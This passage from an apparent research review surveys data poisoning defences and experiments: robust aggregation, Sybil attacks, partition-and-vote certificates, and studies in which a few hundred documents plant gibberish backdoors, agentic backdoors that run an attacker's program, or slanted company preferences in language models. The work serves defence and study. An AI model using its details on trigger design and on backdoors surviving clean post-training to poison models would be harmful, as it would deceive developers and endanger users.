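These guarantees limit average error, so they offer little protection against a backdoor. For example, a learner might draw 10,000 documents from each of ten honest sources and two corrupt ones. If the attacker poisons 125 documents in each corrupt source, that is 1.25% of the source, which can change any rule's error there by at most 1.25 percentage points. The learner tolerates differences of two points, so both sources would usually pass. Together they supply 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor.

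An attacker may not even need false labels. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, consider any unwanted outcome of training, such as failure on one particular test input. Suppose it happens with probability μ when nobody interferes, just because of which examples happen to arrive. They prove that an attacker who controls a fraction α of the parties can raise this to at least

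μ^(1 − pα),

using only correctly labelled examples. The number p, between 0 and 1, limits how far the corrupt parties' data may depart from what they would honestly have supplied. At p = 1, an attacker with a tenth of the parties can raise a 1% chance of failure to 1.6%. With one party in a hundred, the chance rises only to 1.05%.

The theorem applies to every learning process, including those that compare sources. It is consistent with the first theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues, because an outcome that was extremely unlikely before the attack stays unlikely. At α = 10%, a chance of one in ten billion becomes one in a billion. The attack is impractical against a large model. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, the attacker simulates the rest of data collection and training before choosing each example. For a language model,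 that could mean a full training run for every planted document.

### Honest sources that differ

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. That is plausible for ten mail companies, but not for a medical journal, a cooking forum and a code archive. If honest sources differ from one another by five percentage points, a learner with 10,000 examples per source and a threshold of two points will keep none of them. The problem gets worse with more examples per source, because the threshold shrinks while the real differences remain.

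In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) considers a learner that must find a single classifier that is accurate for every honest user. Honest users' examples all follow one true labelling rule, but each user has a different mix of inputs, as speakers with different accents would. Qiao proves that the task is impossible if even one user may be an attacker, however much data the learner has. In the proof, only two users supply examples of a certain input, and they disagree about its label. Either could be the attacker, and the other users' data can't help the learner tell which. A developer would face the same problem if only two websites covered an obscure medicine and they disagreed about it.

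The task becomes possible if each user can have a separate classifier. Training n classifiers independently takes n times as much data as training one. Qiao's method shares data among users and needs only about αn + ln n times as much, as long as n isn't large compared with the VC dimension. With 1,000 users and 1% of them corrupt, that is roughly 17 times instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the method tries every possible set of honest users, which takes exponential time, and Qiao conjectures that no fast method can save much data. Separate classifiers also don't suit a chatbot, because someone who asks about the medicine wants the true answer rather than the one that fits a particular website.

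Most other results on this problem come from *federated learning*, in which parties keep their data and send a server only *updates*, the model changes computed from their data. A *Byzantine* party is one that may send the server anything. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when one update looks very unlike the rest, the server cannot tell whether it is an attack or comes from an honest party whose data are unusual and therefore especially valuable.

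They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared several ways of combining updates. Either every party had the same mix of digits, or the parties had different ones. These are the percentages of test digits that the networks recognised:

| How the server combines updates | No attackers, same mix | No attackers, different mixes | 20% attackers, same mix | 20% attackers, different mixes |
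|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Median of each parameter's change | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Krum (picks the one update closest to its neighbours) | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Centred clipping (limits how far any update can pull) | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

In the tests without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others. When only a few parties held the rare digits, the median and Krum treated those parties as outliers, and the networks learned little beyond the two or three most common digits. In the other tests, the attackers sent exact copies of one honest party's updates. No filter can remove such a copy without the risk of removing the original. Against this attack, the median and Krum, which look for a typical update, did far worse than plain averaging, which has no defence.

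Karimireddy and colleagues improved these methods by first averaging the updates in random pairs. These averages resemble one another more than the single updates do, but attackers can spoil up to twice the fraction of them. When sources had different mixes of data and 20% of them were attackers, pairing raised the median's score from 64.3% to 78.6% and Krum's from 37.3% to 53.2%.

They also proved that some damage is unavoidable. If honest updates differ from their average by a mean squared distance of ζ², no method can guarantee an error below the order of αζ², however long the training lasts. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a more realistic measure, in which honest parties may disagree more when the model is far from its optimum. The mean squared distance may be as large as

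G² + B² × (size of the average honest update)².

They prove that meaningful guarantees are possible only if α is less than 1/(2 + B²). The familiar limit of one half applies only when B is zero. It drops to a third at B = 1 and a sixth at B = 2. Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to

αG²/(1 − (2 + B²)α).

Under this formula, the benefit of adding honest sources can disappear if they are too varied. Suppose that ten of 100 sources are corrupt and B is zero, so the error is proportional to 0.125G², where G is the typical disagreement among honest sources. Adding 900 honest sources of the same kind cuts the error about twelvefold, to about 0.010G². But if the new sources are so varied that G rises by a factor of 3.5, G² also rises about twelvefold and cancels the improvement. A developer who adds sources because they differ from the existing ones makes dilution more effective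 on the new subjects, but also makes an attacker harder to recognise by comparison with other sources.

Karimireddy and colleagues found a case where the floor doesn't apply. If a model is flexible enough to fit every honest party's data perfectly, honest updates all shrink towards zero near the end of training, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. The disagreement among honest parties must also be small enough for the given α. Large language models probably don't fit their data this closely during pretraining, because they are trained on most of their text only a few times and no model can predict it perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. They note that differences between honest parties make backdoors easier to plant, and they leave defending against backdoors as an open problem.

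### One party posing as many

Every result so far counts sources, so an attacker can gain from having more of them. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, described this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such networks guard against bad members by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one party poses as several. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such posing is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all parties having about equal resources.

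A learner that gives every source equal weight is especially vulnerable to an attacker who can create many sources. Suppose ten honest websites have 10,000 pages each, and an attacker sets up eleven sites with 100 pages each. The attacker's 1,100 pages are about 1% of the pool, so ordinary training on the merged data would dilute them. But the attacker controls a majority of the sources, so a learner that keeps only sources that agree with at least half of the others would keep the eleven planted sites and discard the honest ones. If new sources are easy to create, comparing sources can therefore be worse than ignoring where the data came from. Weighting each site by its size would prevent this particular attack, though an attacker can also generate more pages.

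According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate such attacks completely, and it works only if the authority ensures that each party gets exactly one identity. Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. A developer who buys data from a dozen contractors can check who owns them, although hidden subcontracting may still link them. Nobody checks who owns the millions of sites in a web crawl.

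A small set of trusted data avoids the need to count votes. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compute each source's discrepancy dᵢ from a reference set that the developer has checked. They then choose weights wᵢ, which add up to one, to minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the size of source i. The first sum favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. The developer sets λ to balance the two. For example, suppose three sources have 10,000 examples each and discrepancies of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5. Dropping the third instead of weighting all three equally lowers the first sum by 0.16 and raises the second part by only 0.0013λ, so it is worthwhile unless λ is above about 120.

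In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, this method did better than training on all the data or on the reference set alone, for every amount and kind of corruption they tried. It needs no honest majority, and an attacker gains no votes by splitting one source into many. But their theory assumes that each source draws its examples independently from some distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tailors examples to the rest of the data. The method will also give less weight to an honest source that specialises in a subject missing from the reference set. And with a small reference set, it can detect only large differences. With 400 checked examples, s(n) is about 0.05, so a source in which one document in twenty is poisoned may look no worse than an honest one.

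## Training methods that turn separate sources into a guarantee

A developer who compares sources can miss one that is only lightly poisoned. Another approach limits how much any one part of the data can influence an answer, without trying to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the standard version for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, in which separate models learn from separate parts of the data and then vote.

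### Partition and vote

The developer first splits the training data into parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example to one part based only on the example itself. Adding or altering one example therefore never moves another to a different part. The developer then trains one model on each part. Training must be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each part's examples and fixing the random numbers used in training. When an input arrives, every model answers it, and the most common answer becomes the output.

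Suppose poison reaches at most k of the parts. The remaining models are exactly the ones the developer would have trained without an attack, so at most k votes can change. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The answer therefore stands whenever

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2k.

Researchers call this kind of guarantee a *certificate*. If 20 models vote 14 to 6, three corrupt parts can narrow the vote to 11 to 9 at worst, while a fourth could produce a tie. The certificate therefore holds for up to three corrupt parts, however much poison they contain and whatever the attacker knows about the training method.

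The argument also works in reverse, so developers can use it without knowing whether their data are clean. If the trained models vote 14 to 6, and poison has reached no more than three parts, then clean data would have produced the same answer. Unlike the theorems on average error, this guarantee holds for each input separately, including inputs that contain a trigger. It ensures only that the attacker didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

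### One source, one part

Levine and Feizi's certificates are stated as a number of poisoned examples, and their rule assigns images to parts more or less at random. This works poorly when a corrupt source has many documents. If a developer spreads a source's 250 poisoned documents at random over 20 parts, each part receives about 12. The chance that even one part receives none is less than one in 10,000, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

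The rule can instead assign each example to a part by its source. If everything from one website or contractor goes into the same part, a corrupt source can change only one vote, whether it supplies 250 documents or 250 million. The vote of 14 to 6 then withstands any three corrupt sources. Merging the sources would lose this separation. Keeping them separate also makes the argument from independent parties precise, because an attacker has to compromise a specific number of parties to change the result.

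But the certificate depends on how many parts are corrupted, not on how many sources the data came from. A developer who divides a million websites among 20 parts has no guarantee against ten corrupt sites, because they may fall into ten different parts. If the assignment is random, ten sites will reach about eight parts on average. Starting with a thousand websites instead of a million would make almost no difference. Putting sites with the same owner or hosting company into the same part would help, since one act might compromise them all, but it would not protect against comments planted on thousands of unrelated sites.

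Cleaning the data can also make the separate parts depend on each other. If two parts contain the same text and the developer deletes one copy, what remains in one part depends on what was in the other. A quality filter trained on the whole corpus creates a similar dependence. If all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, the certificate covers only the later training data, because poison in the pretraining corpus could affect every vote.

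### How many parts a dataset can support

More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 60,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with the ensemble still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

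| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy on digits. The photographs are harder to classify, and going from 50 parts to 250 made even their certificates worse. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tried a still harder task, sorting 1.28 million images into 1,000 categories. A single model chose the right category 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16.

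As a rule of thumb, if one model needs n examples to reach acceptable accuracy, a dataset of N examples can be split into about N/n parts, with a separate model trained on each. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) implies that if these models learn as efficiently as possible, any other method could withstand at most a constant factor more poison.

With partition and vote, doubling the clean data doubles the number of parts of a given size, and so roughly doubles the number of corrupt sources that the vote can withstand. Extra sources add this protection only if the developer uses them to create more parts. Ordinary training gained no such protection from extra clean data against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

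Later methods get better certificates from the same data. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) train several models on each example. For instance, a developer might divide the data into 200 small pieces and train each of 200 models on ten of them, which is still a twentieth of the data. A corrupt source in one piece reaches ten models, but some of them may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting those.

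Suppose these models vote 140 to 60, the same proportions as 14 to 6. If all ten of a source's models favour the winner, corrupting that source narrows the lead of 80 by 20. If they split seven to three, it narrows the lead by only 14. In the ideal case where every source's models split this way, the answer would survive five corrupt sources instead of three. The measured gains were modest, adding at most 4.8 percentage points to the share of test images with a certificate, and the number of models to train grows with the number of models trained on each example.

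The basic certificate also assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's prediction. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for attackers who can change only labels, and calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's prediction. With the photographs split into ten parts, the new certificate covered up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than the older one did with 1,000 parts. The calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. It would probably help less against a corrupt source, which can change many labels in the same part.

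### Certified text generation

Text is harder to certify than a single label because each token depends on the ones before it and there are many harmless ways to phrase the same answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. A response is *stable* if the attacker can't change any of its tokens. It is *valid* if the attacker may change its wording but can't make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output.

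For example, suppose 20 models are voting on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Ten vote for "Sorry", eight for "I" and two for "Sure". Two corrupt parts could make "I" the winner, so the first word is not very stable, but "I" may also begin a refusal. Making "Sure" the outright winner would take six corrupt parts, because it has to overtake both rivals. The models vote on a longer passage one token at a time, so changing the passage takes only as many corrupt parts as changing its least secure token.

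Ghitu and Wicker first tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the copies vote. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can guarantee. If each part held one contractor's work, the same votes would withstand the corruption of nearly half the contractors.

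The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each part had only 100 examples, so much of the models' ability probably came from their shared pretraining, which the certificate doesn't cover. Answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel could remove the delay.

A second test used preference data, in which people mark the better of two responses. Ghitu and Wicker divided these data into 20 parts and trained three language models of one to four billion parameters. The table gives the ranges across the three models under the basic voting method, and its last two columns are average lengths.

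| Corrupt examples or parts | Prompts with a stable first token | Stable tokens | Tokens before a harmful response could continue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86–95% | 5.8–6.3 | 20–25 |
| 3 | 66–83% | 2.6–3.5 | 19–24 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 0.3–0.5 | 8–9 |

Adding a runoff between the leading answers raised the share of stable first tokens to between 42% and 62% when nine parts were corrupt. The method still can't guarantee that a whole paragraph will stay the same, but its guarantees against a specified harmful response extend further.

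### When poison reaches every part

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the ensemble directly, manipulating 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject whenever a trigger was present. They measured success as the increase in such mentions over a model trained on clean data. With Donald Trump as the subject, success on the one-billion-parameter OLMo model was 35.7% for a single model and 1.5% for an ensemble of 20. The ensemble resisted the attack better than the single model in all 24 combinations of model, subject and randomness setting, and success against it never exceeded 5.7%.

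The certificate can't explain this result, because it covers at most nine parts and the manipulated examples, which came from across the whole dataset, would have reached all 20. In Wang and Feizi's own experiments, each model needed a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, which likely explains the result. When they scattered poisoned images over 16 parts, each part had about the same proportion of poisoned images as the full dataset but only a sixteenth as many. With 32 poisoned images and a conspicuous trigger, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single model and 22.5% against the ensemble. With 384 poisoned images, the rates were 98.3% and 97.3%, so the attacker could overcome the division by supplying more.

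Voting can also suppress a behaviour that each model shows less than half the time. But in Ghitu and Wicker's test, the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each model in the ensemble for 250. The smaller models may have resisted the attack partly because they had less time to learn it, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shorter training from that of voting.

A developer therefore has to choose between two kinds of protection. Spreading a source's documents across several models gives each model fewer poisoned examples, which may be too few to affect it, but offers no guarantee if the attacker adds more. If all of the source's documents go to one model, the attacker will probably corrupt that model, but the others are protected.

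### Guarantees and defences for a single model

Some methods avoid the extra computation of running an ensemble. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calculates the range of values each model parameter could reach if an attacker controlled up to a certain number of examples in every batch, and updates these ranges at each training step. An answer is certified if the finished model would give it for every combination of parameter values within the ranges.

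Dilution provably helps here, since larger batches gave tighter guarantees by reducing the weight of the same number of poisoned examples in each update. But the ranges widen as training continues, especially in larger networks. Sosnin and colleagues tested small networks on tasks such as predicting household electricity use, and report that their method never beat partition and vote on handwritten digits. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that when there are many possible answers, the guarantees can become meaningless after only a few training steps.

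Robust averaging in federated learning also produces one model. Besides Krum, one common method is the *trimmed mean*, which sorts the proposed changes to each parameter, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Both methods look for unusual updates, but a backdoor on rare inputs may need only a small change that resembles honest variation, and several participants can each contribute part of it. Researchers had published attacks of both kinds by 2020. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, still found that standard robust averaging did not stop strong targeted backdoors.

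The results depend heavily on the method and the attack. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with a trimmed mean and 6.4% with Krum. Tests on clean data did not reveal the backdoor. The study had only four participants. In a separate test, two of them sent coordinated malicious updates, and the trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging. Krum's advantage may also disappear when an attacker plans for Krum. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack designed to make Krum select the malicious update.

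### What a language model would lose

Training an ensemble needn't take longer than training one model. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as they added parts, and training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But the ensemble was slower to use, taking 119 seconds to classify 50,000 test images instead of 15, though larger batches cut this to 78. For a chatbot with many users, the time needed to run the ensemble could matter more than the time needed to train it, because it recurs with every query.

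The loss of knowledge is harder to avoid. If a developer divided Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens among 20 models, each would train on about 300 billion. Common facts would appear in every part, but if only one medical website described a drug's rare side effect, only one model would learn it, and the other 19 could outvote that model. Scattering the site's pages across the parts would at least give several models a chance to learn the fact.

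To withstand three corrupt sources, the correct answer needs a lead of at least seven votes. That requires 14 of the 20 models to have learned the fact if the rest all give the same wrong answer, but only eight if the rest all give different answers. When a certificate guarantees that no single source can change an answer, a single honest source cannot correct a wrong one either. On obscure subjects, where poison can easily make up a large share of the relevant data, the ensemble may have no certified answer.

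### Separate training in current language models

No developer appears to have published a pretraining recipe for a large language model that keeps all its sources separate and takes a vote among the resulting models. The closest is probably *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for organisations that can't share their data. The team first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of pooled public web text. Each data owner would then train an extra module, called an *expert*, on its own dataset. The team simulated seven owners, with datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts. In the combined model, a *router* chooses which experts process each token.

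Separate training reduced performance only slightly. In a smaller test with four datasets, the combined model averaged 47.8 points on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

But routing does not provide the protection of a vote. The router tends to send text about mathematics to the mathematics expert, so a poisoned mathematics dataset would have the most influence on questions about mathematics. Routing lets a single source contribute rare knowledge, but also falsehoods if that source is corrupt. Its advantage is that once someone discovers the poison, the developer can delete that owner's expert without retraining the rest. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse but performance on unrelated tasks barely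 changed. Deleting an expert would not remove poison from the shared public model.

More recently, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) separated training by skill, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining one model on everything. Averaging the weights of separately trained models scored 36.9 at best. The method also averages some layers that the experts share, so deleting one expert might leave traces of its data behind. *EMO* (2026) moves further from separating training by source. Its experts specialise during joint training, without predefined labels for the data, because such labels can be ambiguous and hard to obtain for a pretraining corpus.

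## Pretraining experiments on three kinds of damage

Developers of most large language models pool their training data, so the guarantees for separated sources don't apply to these models. To find out how much poison such a model can tolerate, researchers add a known amount to a corpus and train a model on it from scratch. Of four recent studies of this kind, two test backdoors, one tests slanted beliefs, and one measures general loss of quality.

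None of the four studies varied the number of sources. One changed the volume of clean data around a fixed number of poisoned documents, and the others mainly changed the amount of poison. The models were trained on text with no record of who wrote it, so 250 poisoned documents from one website would have had the same effect as one document from each of 250 websites, if the words and their order were the same. These experiments therefore test the argument from dilution, but they can't show whether having more independent parties helps. Testing that would require drawing the same volume of text from a thousand sites in one run and from a million in another. Other researchers may have tried this.

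### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In earlier work, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of harmful behaviour. But as Souly and colleagues point out, all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, whatever their size. Comparing them therefore couldn't show what happens to an attack when the amount of clean data grows, as it normally does when developers train larger models.

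Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of how much text makes the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, and ran each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

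The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The next table works out how thinly they were spread.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison share with 250 documents | Tokens per poisoned document |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 24 million |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 96 million |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 80 million |
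| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 320 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 in every set-up by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The backdoor was about as strong in the last row of the table as in the first, even though the poison share was 43 times smaller.

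That is strong evidence against dilution as a defence, but model size grew along with the data over most of that range. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so Souly and colleagues allow that the extra clean data may have weakened the attack while the extra parameters made up for it. Only the runs on half and double the usual data hold model size constant. Extra clean text made little difference in those runs too, but the amount of it only grew fourfold. A developer who trained a 13-billion-parameter model on all of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would be using 23 times as much text as the largest run, and we can't infer the result for that model from this table.

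The three poison counts are also far apart, so the results at the end of training would look the same if the number of documents needed had risen from 110 for the smallest corpus to 240 for the largest. Results during training give finer evidence. Each model read poisoned documents at a steady rate, so the team could see how many it had read by the time the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 documents, the curves for all the models overlapped. A large increase in the required number would have separated them.

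### Density, order and fading

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues did their remaining pretraining tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published saved copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from one of these copies with poisoned examples mixed in. This time, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, far more than in the main runs, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They were able to fit a formula to the Pythia results without including a term for dataset size.

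At each step of training, a model reads a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters once. The team next varied the share of poison in the poisoned batches (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Spacing the poisoned batches further apart didn't change the number of poisoned examples the model needed to learn the behaviour. Putting more poison in each batch raised that number, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. The team expects this to matter little in a real attack, where a batch would rarely contain much poison.

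To test the effect of timing, the researchers gave the same number of wholly poisoned batches to copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches. Earlier training on clean text therefore seems to give a model no resistance to the backdoor, even when there is four times as much of it.

Training on clean text after the poison stopped did slowly lower the attack success rate. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took more clean training than the last. How fast the backdoor faded also depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and found no clear pattern. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first it sometimes responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but this soon stopped,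 which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

Fading helps explain why it matters where a developer puts the extra clean data. Mixing it in throughout training lengthens the gaps between poisoned documents, but the 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor despite gaps of about a billion tokens. A long stretch of trusted text at the end of training might limit the damage more, though nobody knows how long it would have to be.

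A small amount of clean data can also greatly weaken a backdoor if it addresses the planted behaviour. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This is an optimistic test, since the examples trained directly against answering in German, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely. Safety training does target harmful answers, however, so it may well weaken a backdoor that produces them. Souly and colleagues gave their 72 main models no training after pretraining, so their figure of 250 documents is for a kind of model that few people ever use.

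### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

*Post-training* means all the stages after pretraining, including fine-tuning. According to Souly and colleagues, it mostly removed a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers, but Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how poisoned pretraining data affects a working agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. Post-training used only clean data and had three steps: fine-tuning on good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks that a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

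The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary-looking pattern that can turn up in the victim's own requests. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it obeyed the attacker at least once. These are the averages over three runs at a poison share of 0.1%, for the stronger of two poison designs:

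| Parameters | Ordinary-looking trigger | Unusual trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries raises the reported percentages. An agent that obeyed the attacker on 8% of independent tries would do so at least once in 32 tries 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems fair for an attack that takes over a computer, but their percentages are not comparable with success rates from a single try.

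Clean post-training had almost no effect on the stronger backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first step and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On a standard set of computer tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average scores on general benchmarks were within one point of a clean model's.

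The team then lowered the amount of poison, using the unusual trigger and the largest model. They could afford only one run at each level:

| Poison share | Poisoned documents (approximate) | Success in 32 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The first row is one of the three runs averaged to get the 10.5% in the earlier table, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. Runs vary so much that the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is too small to interpret. The drop from 20% to about 1% is much larger and probably real.

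That drop is not clear evidence that dilution works, or clear evidence against the result of Souly and colleagues. Every run used 100 billion tokens, so a run with a tenth of the poison share also had a tenth of the poisoned documents. The attack may have weakened because poison made up a smaller share of the text, or because the model had fewer poisoned examples to learn from. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed to keep the 500,000 poisoned documents and add more clean text.

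The results show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. The 2,500 documents in the last row produced a backdoor that rarely worked, even though they came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model three times as large. Running a particular command after three stages of clean training is a more demanding behaviour than writing gibberish straight after pretraining, and it may take more poison. The content of the poison also matters. At the same 0.1% share and with the ordinary-looking trigger, the weaker of the two designs reached 3.2% and the stronger reached 92.7%.

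### Slanted beliefs

Slanted beliefs might be easier to dilute than backdoors, because honest pages discuss the same subjects. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison could make a model favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data.

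For each pair of companies, the team wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the attacker's choice. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probability that the model gave to the slanted answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The clean model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5% before fine-tuning and 51.3% after it. The poisoned models of that size compare with it as follows:

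| Poison share | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Before fine-tuning, cutting the poison share a hundredfold removed less than half of the effect. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of it at every share. Each pair of companies had 20 test questions, so a shift of two or three points could be chance. With another of the three text formats tested, the shift at this model size disappeared. The smallest model kept more of the effect. At a poison share of 0.1%, fine-tuning reduced its shift from 18.6 points to 7.4.

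The study wasn't designed to separate share from count, but its full results allow a rough comparison. The corpora grew with the models, so a small model with a high poison share sometimes read about as much poison as a large model with a low one. Multiplying each share by the number of training tokens gives four such matches, all before fine-tuning:

| Poison tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
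|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.26–0.28 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 0.52–0.60 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5.2–6.0 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 |

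The amount of poison predicts the slant much better than its share of the training data does, at least until the effect levels off at about 20 points. The share differs tenfold within each row, but in three of the four rows the shifts are within two points of each other. When the share stays at 0.001% and the amount of poison grows twentyfold, from the smallest model to the largest, the shift rises from 3.0 points to 11.2. As with the backdoors, larger models may make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example.

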